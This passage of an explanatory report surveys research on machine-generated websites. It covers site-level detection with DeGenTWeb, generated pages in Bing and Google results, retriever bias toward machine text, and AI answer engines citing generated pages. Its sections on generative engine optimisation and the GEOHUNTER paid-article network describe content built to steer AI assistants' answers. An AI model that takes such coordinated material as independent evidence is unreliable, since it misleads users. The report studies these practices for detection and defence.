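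But people can fake or buy reputation too. Google mainly evaluates individual pages, but it also uses signals about the whole site, so a domain that earned links as a medical charity may still benefit from them after a casino operator buys it. Google banned this practice, which it calls expired domain abuse, on the same day it banned scaled content abuse. Links also take time to build up, so a ranking system that relied on them entirely would keep out useful new sites along with generated ones.

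### How DeGenTWeb identifies a generated site

The most thorough study of generated sites in search results comes from He and Govindan, whose tests of Binoculars came up earlier. Their system, DeGenTWeb, classifies whole sites, because one page gives too little evidence. It looks for sites whose informational text is mostly machine-generated with little human input, and it works as follows:

1. Extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus, footers and other boilerplate.
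2. Keep only English pages with at least 200 tokens of continuous prose, and drop any page that shares more than half its text with other pages on the site.
3. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars, which gives lower scores to text that looks machine-generated. A site with fewer than 15 suitable pages gets no verdict.
4. Summarise the 15 scores by their 10th, 20th and so on up to their 90th percentiles.
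5. Multiply each of these nine numbers by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off.

The last step is a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns the nine weights and the cut-off from labelled sites. With only ten numbers to learn, it can't memorise its training examples. The percentiles let the classifier use the whole spread of a site's scores. For example, a human-written site might have scores from 0.88 to 1.10 and a generated one from 0.75 to 0.92. A single page with a score of 0.90 could come from either site, but the two spreads are easy to tell apart.

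For human-written examples, He and Govindan used 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had captured in October 2014. They made generated examples by replacing the main text on copies of 1,172 of these sites. One of eight language models summarised each page, then wrote the replacement from the summary alone. The rest of the page stayed the same, so the classifier couldn't rely on layout.

The researchers trained and tested DeGenTWeb 30 times with different random splits. In nine out of ten trials, it mislabelled no more than 0.12% of human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of generated ones. It missed between 2% and 3% of the 84 sites that they built in 2025 with Wix and B12, two commercial AI website builders. When a model had only polished human text, it labelled at most 0.6% of sites as generated, so it doesn't flag sites just for using AI.

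Much of this accuracy comes from choosing suitable pages. The table gives the error rates as He and Govindan added each filter.

| Pages used | Human sites mislabelled | Generated sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| With at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| And mostly continuous prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| And mostly not repeated on the site | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Using 15 pages per site instead of one also reduced the share of generated sites the system missed, from 15.2% to 1.5%. If errors on different pages were independent, a simple majority vote among 15 pages would miss fewer than 0.1%. The higher actual rate means that when Binoculars misjudges one page, it tends to misjudge others on the same site.

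### Generated sites in Bing's results

He and Govindan then searched Bing, because its API returned the same results as its website and Google's didn't. Between February and August 2025, they ran 10,000 queries taken from the titles of wikiHow articles and collected the top 20 results for each. The results came from 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable pages to classify.

DeGenTWeb classified 2,470 of those sites, or 13.6%, as generated. At least one appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These percentages can exaggerate how common generated sites are in the results, because a query counts even if nine of its ten results are human-written. Each generated site appeared about six times, so together they made up about 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or one in 13. The true share is probably higher, since about two-thirds of the sites were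 left unclassified.

False positives can't explain much of this. At a rate of 0.12%, only about 22 of the 18,169 sites would be wrongly flagged. The rate may be higher for recent sites than for those from 2014, but a random sample from Common Crawl provides a rough check. DeGenTWeb flagged only 2.0% of the sampled sites first archived in the second half of 2022, and most sites from that period must have been human-written. Even if all of those flags were wrong, about 12% of the sites in Bing's results would still be generated, assuming how-to sites are no harder to judge.

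Generated sites also ranked almost as high as the rest. Their median rank was 12, against 11 for other sites, and their average rank was 11.7 against 11.2. He and Govindan conclude that Bing doesn't seem to push generated sites down much.

This conclusion holds only for sites that had already reached the top 20. If Bing had removed nine out of ten generated sites and ranked the rest normally, the ranks would look the same. Measuring how many Bing filters out requires knowing how common generated sites are among all the sites that could have answered the queries. The random sample from Common Crawl is only a rough guide. DeGenTWeb flagged 7.3% of it, about half the share in Bing's results, but many sites in the sample date from before ChatGPT. Among sites first archived in the first half of 2025, when He and Govindan ran most of their searches, the share was 25%. Bing's results also contained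 older sites, so neither comparison shows whether Bing favours or filters generated sites.

### Old domains with new text

Two-thirds of the generated sites in Bing's results (1,669) had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Of these, 20% had apparently been empty or "parked" until then, and another 14% had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. For other sites, the corresponding figures were under 2% and about 4%. The domain of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A site named after the game of hacky sack later published injury advice.

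Cases like these look much like the expired domain abuse that Google bans. He and Govindan didn't test whether the old links helped the sites rank, but such a benefit would explain why someone would want a think tank's old domain for articles about tattoos.

Most of the other old sites seem to have switched from human to generated text while in operation. Binoculars flagged about 5% of their pages from before ChatGPT's release and 65% of those from after it. One site's car-maintenance guides began with a stray formatting mark that chatbots put around code. The sites also started to publish faster. After the release, the number of newly archived pages rose 2.3-fold for the typical generated site and fell by 30% for the typical other site.

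A site that switches from human-written to generated text poses a particular problem for a search engine that relies on reputation, because the site keeps the links it earned with its earlier text.

### Who runs generated sites, and why

In the Common Crawl sample, 80% of generated sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising, commission on sales or a service to sell, compared with 60% of other sites. Many belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had used a model to fill their pages. Personal sites and those of organisations were rarely generated. In Bing's results, generated sites were no more likely than others to have a financial incentive, possibly because how-to queries attract commercial sites of every kind.

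Generated sites seem to depend on visitors who come once. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and the gap appeared in every category. Generated sites were also more likely to use Google's AdSense, which is easy to join, and less likely to use advertising networks that accept only high-quality sites. A site without regular readers constantly needs new visitors, and search engines are an obvious source.

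Some owners run many generated sites. AdSense gives each payee an ID, so sites with the same ID earn advertising income for the same payee. Of the generated sites with an AdSense ID, 17.3% shared it with another site in the sample, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group had 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. These sites covered subjects such as recipes and home life, and each was devoted to a narrow keyword like "eggs". Every site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

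Another group had 32 nearly identical sites with no advertising. All of them linked to sites in a Russian network called SAPE, whose customers pay for links to rank higher. The articles about jewellery and science apparently existed only to carry the links, so these sites could be profitable without any readers.

He and Govindan found both groups from shared IDs and software, after a detector had picked out the sites. A search engine could start from those connections instead of a detector's results. Google runs AdSense, so it knows which sites earn ad money for the same owner, though it hasn't said whether it uses this to find spam. Shared ownership doesn't prove abuse, since 24 of the 85 groups with a shared ID also included sites that weren't generated.

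### Why DeGenTWeb misses the newest sites

DeGenTWeb worked on Wix sites from 2025, but in September 2026 Wix rebuilt its AI website builder. He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the new version, and DeGenTWeb classified none of them as generated. The typical page scored 0.97 on Binoculars, up from 0.86 a year earlier. Replacing Binoculars with L2D, the best of the other open detectors on these sites, still left a miss rate of 43%.

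The likely cause is that Binoculars, as described earlier, scores text from several 2026 models as human. When nine models from 2026 wrote seven sites each, DeGenTWeb missed every site by five of them and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed 0% to 29% of the sites by each of the other three, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

The method of combining 15 pages still works if the detector works. With Pangram in place of Binoculars, DeGenTWeb identified all 67 new Wix sites. Pangram also correctly classified 1,320 individual pages, 660 Wix posts and 660 human pages from 2014. This test was small, and its machine-generated pages all came from one website builder. With so few human pages, Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

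Classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 in rented computing with Binoculars and would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, which is too much for most academics. A search company could afford Pangram, or could train its own detector and pay only for the computing.

In the Common Crawl sample, the generated share of newly archived sites rose to 25% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. He and Govindan suspect the share fell because site owners had switched to models whose text Binoculars can't detect. Repeating the Bing searches today with the same detector might therefore turn up fewer generated sites even if there were more.

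### AI text in Google's results

*Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) is the largest recent study of Google. Ryan Law is head of content marketing at Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools and has an interest in telling customers what works. The study used Ahrefs' own detector to estimate how much of each page's text was AI-generated. Law acknowledges that the detector makes mistakes but doesn't give an error rate.

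The first part covers about 150,000 pages that ranked in Google's top ten in June 2026. Of the pages in first place, 8.4% had at least 80% AI text, and the share rose fairly steadily to 11.7% in tenth place. Among pages in the top three, the detector classified 5.3% as entirely AI-generated.

If the detector wrongly gave, say, 4% of human pages such a high score, nearly half of the first-place pages it counted would be human-written. The difference between first and tenth place is more reliable, because such errors should be about equally common at every rank.

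Pages in the top ten have already passed Google's filters, so Law also looked at whether pages get into the index at all. Of about 100,000 pages from different domains, Google had indexed 49% of those with under 20% AI text and 40% of those with at least 80%. Most of the drop came early:

| AI text on the page | Indexed by Google |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 49.3% |
| 20–50% | 43.4% |
| 50–80% | 40.7% |
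| 80% or more | 40.4% |

The last two groups are practically equal. If Google were blocking generated pages with a detector, pages that are almost entirely generated should show the largest drop. This is fairly good evidence against an outright ban, though Google had never claimed to have one.

AI-heavy pages differ from other pages in many ways, so the gap in indexing doesn't show that Google penalises AI text even mildly. Suppose Google ignores authorship and indexes 30% of pages on new sites and 55% of pages on established ones. If 60% of AI-heavy pages and 24% of other pages are on new sites, Google will index 40% of the AI-heavy pages and 49% of the others. These made-up numbers reproduce Law's result without any penalty.

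Quality could have the same effect, and Law thinks it is the main cause, because companies that generate pages often repeat common knowledge and leave out links, images and first-hand experience. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure quality, so the claim in its title that Google punishes bad content is an interpretation. The data would also fit a small penalty on AI text, partly hidden by some other advantage such as better matching of pages to popular queries.

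A fairer test would randomly assign pages on the same sites to be written by a person or a model. Even then, a few generated pages on a respected site could do well in search results while a mass-produced site did badly.

### Sites that rise and collapse

Search marketers use the name "Mount AI" for a traffic graph that climbs steeply after a site publishes many generated pages and falls just as steeply some months later. Law credits the consultants Lily Ray and Glenn Gabe with collecting many examples.

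GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update*, written by a search consultant, describes in detail four unnamed sites that lost rankings in that update. One covered a subject where bad information can do serious harm. It had used templates to produce pages for many countries and padded them with AI text. It disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 queries. A second site copied product data from Amazon to earn commission and put AI text at the bottom of its pages. It disappeared for over 14,000 queries. A third, with more than 250,000 pages, redirected its visitors to even riskier sites.

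The fourth site had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them built from templates, but some sections had what looked like genuine contributions from users. Rankings fell across the whole site, including those sections, so mass-produced pages can lower the rankings of human writing on the same domain.

In all four cases, Google had reasons to act besides the AI text, and in the fourth the consultant doesn't mention AI text at all. The choice of cases is also one-sided, because consultants hear from owners whose traffic has collapsed and rarely from those whose generated sites are doing well.

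Law found no such collapse in traffic when he followed about 81,000 pages in two periods between June 2025 and June 2026. Pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in Google's results two to three times as often as AI-heavy ones, but the AI-heavy group had no sudden drop. This doesn't contradict the consultants' cases, because the figures combine many sites, and one site's rise can offset another's fall. The figures also include only pages still online and end before the spam updates of August and September 2026.

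A site can collapse in search results without a penalty. Dan Taylor, a search consultant whom Law quotes, explains that Google may crawl a large new site heavily at first and then cut back if the site lacks the authority to justify it. Pages indexed in the first weeks then drop out of the index, and the owner would see the same graph as after a spam update.

Search engines had trouble with mass-produced pages before generative AI became common. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues followed 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the product reviews in the search results earned commission through affiliate links, although only a small share of those on the web did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Spam sites kept entering and leaving the results as search engines and marketers adjusted to each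 other. The researchers expected generative AI to make the problem worse.

### What a robust filter would have to do

Neither Bing in 2025 nor Google in 2026 had a robust filter, in the sense of one that lets almost no generated sites through. Google isn't trying to build one, and such a filter would also remove accurate generated pages, such as a plumber's page about frozen pipes.

Search engines are better judged by whether they demote mass-produced sites before those sites earn back their setup costs. Suppose a site costs $500 to set up and earns $250 a month from advertising. If Google demotes it after one month, the owner loses $250. If Google takes six months, the owner makes $1,000 and can start again on another domain. Even if Google eventually demotes every such site, a six-month delay leaves the business profitable.

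By this standard, speed matters as much as accuracy, and the evidence on it is discouraging. The site that disappeared from results for 200,000 queries in August had previously ranked for all of them. Spam updates are needed partly because such sites have been getting through. Demotion does have lasting effects, since Google says its systems may need months to detect that a site now follows the rules. This is a real threat to a business that depends on its reputation, but much less of one to someone who runs 18 interchangeable recipe sites.

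Nobody outside the search companies seems to know how long a typical generated site stays in search results. Studies that start from search results leave out the sites that a search engine blocked at once, and consultants' cases leave out the ones it never caught. To find out, researchers would have to pick new generated sites at random, before any of them had ranked, and follow them for a year or two.

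## Whether ranking models prefer generated text

After a search engine filters out spam, it ranks the remaining pages. In laboratory tests, many ranking models give machine-generated text an advantage, even though nobody designed them to. The main cause seems to be their training data.

### How retrievers score a page

A retriever is the model in a search system that scores how well a page or passage matches a query. Term-based retrievers such as BM25 match words, so they can miss a passage about "automobile repair" when the query is "fixing a car".

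Neural retrievers compare meanings instead, using vectors from a language model like those in the search of stored output. The score is usually the dot product of the vectors, or embeddings, of the query q and the passage d:

score = h(q) · h(d)

If the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.7, 0.5) scores 0.86 and a passage at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.62, so the first ranks higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

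Developers typically train a neural retriever on queries paired with passages that people have labelled relevant. Training raises the scores of these "positives" and lowers the scores of other passages, the "negatives". The labels usually come from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries and passages.

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tended to rank machine-generated passages above human ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. Xion and Nejdl reproduced the result with four retrievers in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), using human passages and versions rewritten by Llama 2. On a dataset of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked the correct human passage first for 15.3% of queries and its rewritten version first for 24.7%.

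### Thirteen retrievers, fourteen datasets

The broadest test comes from Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. (This is a different Huang from the one behind SnapJudge.) They ran 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets in which each human passage has a machine version meant to keep its meaning. For each query, they looked at the top five results and gave rank i the weight

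wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

so that higher ranks count for more. Their measure is the human share of the total weight minus the machine share. It runs from −1, when all five passages are machine-generated, to 1, when all five are human.

The weights for the five ranks are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. If machine passages are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, their weights total 1.89 and those of the human passages total 1.06. The measure is then (1.06 − 1.89) / 2.95, or about −0.28.

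Earlier studies counted only passages labelled relevant, which can give the wrong answer when labels are incomplete. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, an older paper by the same team (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which human passages take six of the top ten places, including the first two. Those two are unlabelled, so a relevance-based score favours the machine passages by 0.93 to 0.68.

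The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets. Of these 70 results, 61 were statistically significant, and they ranged from −0.01 to −0.34. A value of −0.1 means that machine passages had 55% of the weight and human passages 45%. Many of the results were small, and they are not all independent because three of the datasets share one collection of passages.

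The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Five were general-purpose embedding models, trained on many kinds of data. One of them, BCE, favoured human text on 12 datasets, and another, GTE, favoured machine text on 13. The other three were trained without relevance labels, and one of those, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 datasets.

Machine versions were often shorter than the originals, which could have helped them rank higher, so Huang and colleagues lengthened them and repeated the test. The size of the preference changed, but the retrievers trained on labels still ranked machine text higher.

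### A shortcut in the relevance labels

Huang and colleagues think that these retrievers learn a shortcut. In MS MARCO, passages that people labelled relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, as measured by lower perplexity. Their words are also slightly more specific, as measured by inverse document frequency:

IDF = log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in 10 of them scores 11.4 and a word found in 100,000 scores 2.3. Machine versions of a passage differ from the human originals in the same two ways.

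This kind of training rewards a retriever for using such differences, because the ideal score depends on the logarithm of how much more common a passage is among positives than among negatives. If fluent passages are twice as common among positives as among negatives, whatever the query, fluency alone adds log 2, or about 0.69, to a passage's ideal score. A fluent machine-generated passage gets this increase without being more relevant.

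The direct evidence that perplexity or word rarity affects retrievers' scores is weak. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and the scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation. The correlation for word rarity was even smaller. Xion and Nejdl compared the human and machine versions of each relevant passage, measuring perplexity with the retriever's own encoder. The version with lower perplexity got the higher score about half the time or less, and only 42% of the time for one retriever on scientific claims.

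The embeddings provide stronger evidence. When Huang and colleagues subtracted each human passage's embedding from that of its machine version, the differences pointed in similar directions across datasets. This direction also partly matched the direction from negative to positive passages in MS MARCO, far more closely than random vectors would. So the features that mark a passage as machine-generated overlap with those the retriever has learned to associate with relevance, though it's unclear which features of the text are responsible.

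### Training data and the direction of the bias

To test the effect of relevance labels, Huang and colleagues took the three retrievers that had learned without them and trained each on MS MARCO's labelled data. Afterwards, 38 of 42 results favoured machine text. On MS MARCO, SimCSE's result went from 0.384 in favour of human text to 0.053 in favour of machine text.

Xion and Nejdl varied the training data more widely. The table shows how often the retriever Contriever ranked the correct passage first on a dataset of general questions, where every passage had a human and a machine version.

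| Training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Same dataset, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Same dataset, machine versions | 22.1% | 36.7% |

On these questions, all four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on human passages favoured human text, so relevance labels don't always lead to a preference for machine text. On scientific claims, the same kind of training had mixed results, and they don't know why.

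Training on machine versions instead of the human originals had a more consistent effect. It shifted preference towards machine text in all eight combinations of four retrievers and two datasets. In seven of the eight, the retriever trained on machine versions ranked machine versions first more often than human ones.

The effect of MS MARCO is less uniform than both papers suggest. Training on it often weakened a retriever's preference for machine text if that preference was already strong. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Contriever's score went from −0.273 to −0.004 on one dataset of questions. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whatever their preference beforehand. Some of the retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on MS MARCO themselves became much worse at finding the right passage, so those runs are weak evidence. But the public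 versions of Contriever and E5, whose developers had trained them on MS MARCO, favoured machine text on both datasets.

### Two ways to reduce it

If positives and negatives differ in style, developers can choose negatives closer in style to the positives. Huang and colleagues trained a retriever whose negatives were all passages that people had labelled relevant to some other query. Its average preference was −0.023, compared with −0.097 for the standard method, which adds negatives that closely resemble a right answer. But the retriever was also less accurate, because it had fewer difficult examples to learn from.

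Their other remedy works on a retriever that is already trained. It removes the part of each passage's embedding v that lies along the direction n from human to machine text, where n has length 1:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

For example, if n is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (2, 1), then v · n is 2 and the corrected embedding is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along n. They estimated n from 1,100 pairs of passages, leaving out the dataset they were about to test. Averaged over five datasets, the correction left 10% of ANCE's preference and 48% to 67% of the preference of four other retrievers.

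The direction came from text generated by Llama 2. Correcting for it also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on text by the newer Qwen3-32B, so the correction doesn't seem to depend on one generator. A search company could apply the correction without identifying which pages are machine-generated.

### When a machine writes the query too

Term-based retrievers seemed to have the opposite bias. Huang and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight datasets, using human passages and Llama 3 rewrites, and found that the methods generally favoured the human passages when the queries were also written by humans. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the preference became much weaker or reversed. On one set of online forum questions, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1, and on another dataset it fell from 0.118 to −0.016.

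The likely reason is shared vocabulary. A person may search for "important" and match a human-written page that uses the word, while a model's page on the same subject uses "significant". If a model also rewrites the query, the mismatch shrinks. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how closely the words in the queries matched those in each collection. The difference between the two collections' divergences correlated with the retrievers' preferences at 0.93 to 0.96.

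AI assistants often write their own search queries. A term-based retriever that ranks human-written pages above generated ones when a person writes the query may not do so when an assistant writes it.

### From the laboratory to a commercial engine

Both teams worry about a feedback loop. If retrievers rank machine-generated pages higher, more people and models will read those pages and reuse their wording, and more machine text will end up in the next retrievers' training data. Those retrievers may then favour machine text even more. The experiments support the last step, since training on machine versions increased the preference. Nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a real search engine.

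The experiments isolate the effect of wording by pairing each human passage with a machine-written one that has the same meaning. This is a good way to detect a bias, but it is very unlike the web, where a generated page competes with pages that may contain better information. Commercial engines also use links, reputation and user behaviour, and a small difference in a retriever's score may hardly affect the final order. The results from Bing and Google described earlier show no clear advantage for generated pages.

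Those results don't rule out source bias inside the engines, because a preference for machine wording could partly offset other weaknesses of generated pages. To separate the two effects, a search company would have to apply a correction like the one above to some of its live searches and see whether the share of generated pages in the results falls.

### Generated pages as sources for AI answers

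An AI answer engine retrieves pages, uses a language model to write an answer from them, and cites some of them. If a cited page is machine-generated, the answer is one model's summary of another model's text, and a reader who doesn't open the link is unlikely to notice.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026, *Synthetic Sources?*) submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. They report shares of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those without readable text. If 73% of its cited pages were readable, as in the study overall, the share among readable pages would be about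 10%.

The true shares may be higher. Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of cited pages, the overall share would be about 23%. But some of those articles may have been human-written, in which case its miss rate was lower.

The citations don't seem to contain more machine text than the web as a whole, so even 23% wouldn't show that answer engines favour generated pages. The web-crawl study described earlier estimated that 24% of all pages, and about a third of English ones, were generated. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors and definitions.

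Most generated sources came from sites that the engines rarely cite. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for 2.9% of the generated pages. An engine could avoid many generated pages by citing fewer obscure sites, but it would also lose specialist sites written by people. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement about the use of AI on any of them.

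Answer engines may be more exposed to generated text than ordinary search because they choose different sources. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They measured the overlap between two lists of sources by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the number on at least one. The average for ordinary results and AI Overviews was 0.18, or roughly three shared pages when each list has about nine.

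The AI systems also relied less on popular sites. The first source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Sites that block the crawler Google uses for Gemini were less likely to appear in AI Overviews too, although Google says blocking it doesn't affect whether a site appears there. Many of those sites belong to large news publishers.

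Grossman and colleagues didn't check which pages were machine-generated. In the web-crawl study, the generated share was about 16 percentage points higher on the least linked-to domains than on the most linked-to ones, so a move to less popular sites should bring in more generated text, though the effect may be small. The share of Gemini's sources that came from the thousand most popular sites was about 10 percentage points lower than for ordinary search. Even if that whole difference came from citations moving from the most linked-to domains to the least linked-to, the generated share would rise by only about 1.6 points.

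### Pages written to be cited

Some publishers now write or revise pages so that AI systems will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Detecting optimised pages is a different task from detecting generated ones, because a person may have written an optimised page, and generated pages aren't necessarily optimised.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, showed how easily a detector confuses them. When they used Pangram to look for optimised pages, it wrongly flagged ordinary AI-written pages far more often than ordinary human ones, with a gap of 77 percentage points. That is no fault of Pangram's, which looks for machine wording. Their own detector learns from pairs of texts. If z is its score for a text, training adds two penalties:

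max(0, 2 − z(optimised) + z(original))  
|z(polished) − z(original)|

The first penalty disappears once optimising a page raises its score by at least 2. The second applies to any change in score when a model only polishes the text. Using these penalties cut the gap in false-positive rates from 26 percentage points to 11.

They ran the detector on 10,095 pages from the source lists that Grossman and colleagues had published, and it flagged 8.9%. The share was 8.1% for Google's ordinary results and 9.1% for Gemini's sources. Among pages with a last-modified date in their code, the share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

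Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates because nobody knows which live pages have been optimised. In a separate test, the detector caught 89% of optimised pages and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones, but the ordinary pages all dated from before ChatGPT. The remaining gap of 11 points suggests that the detector makes more mistakes on AI-written pages. If it wrongly flags 11% of those and a quarter of pages are AI-written, these errors alone would produce nearly three of the nine percentage points. They would also make optimisation seem to grow as generated text became more common. The trend is even less certain because only about 20% of the pages had a usable date.

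Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor and used them to trace a network of related accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. On one platform, the typical account had nine followers, so human readers can't have been the main audience there.

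Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the kinds of shopping questions that the network's articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the readable pages that the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if every page that named the relevant client is counted, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Both shares would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose subjects on which the network was active.

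In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. The clients were little-known brands, but there was no comparison with similar brands that hadn't paid, so the 52% can't be attributed to the articles. Clients with more articles weren't named more often, and some also had independent coverage. The data show that paid articles reach AI answers, but not how much they change them.

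Tang and colleagues didn't test whether a model had written the articles, but this may matter little to an assistant, because a hundred accounts repeating one claim can look like a hundred independent sources whoever wrote the text. The network changed the format of its articles after a national television broadcast exposed the practice in March 2026, but its accounts had long shared clients, headlines and posting times. Such connections could help enforce rules like Google's spam policies, which now explicitly cover AI answers. Tang and colleagues also recommend that assistants treat pages from a coordinated group as dependent evidence, which would remove much of the benefit of publishing the same claim many times.
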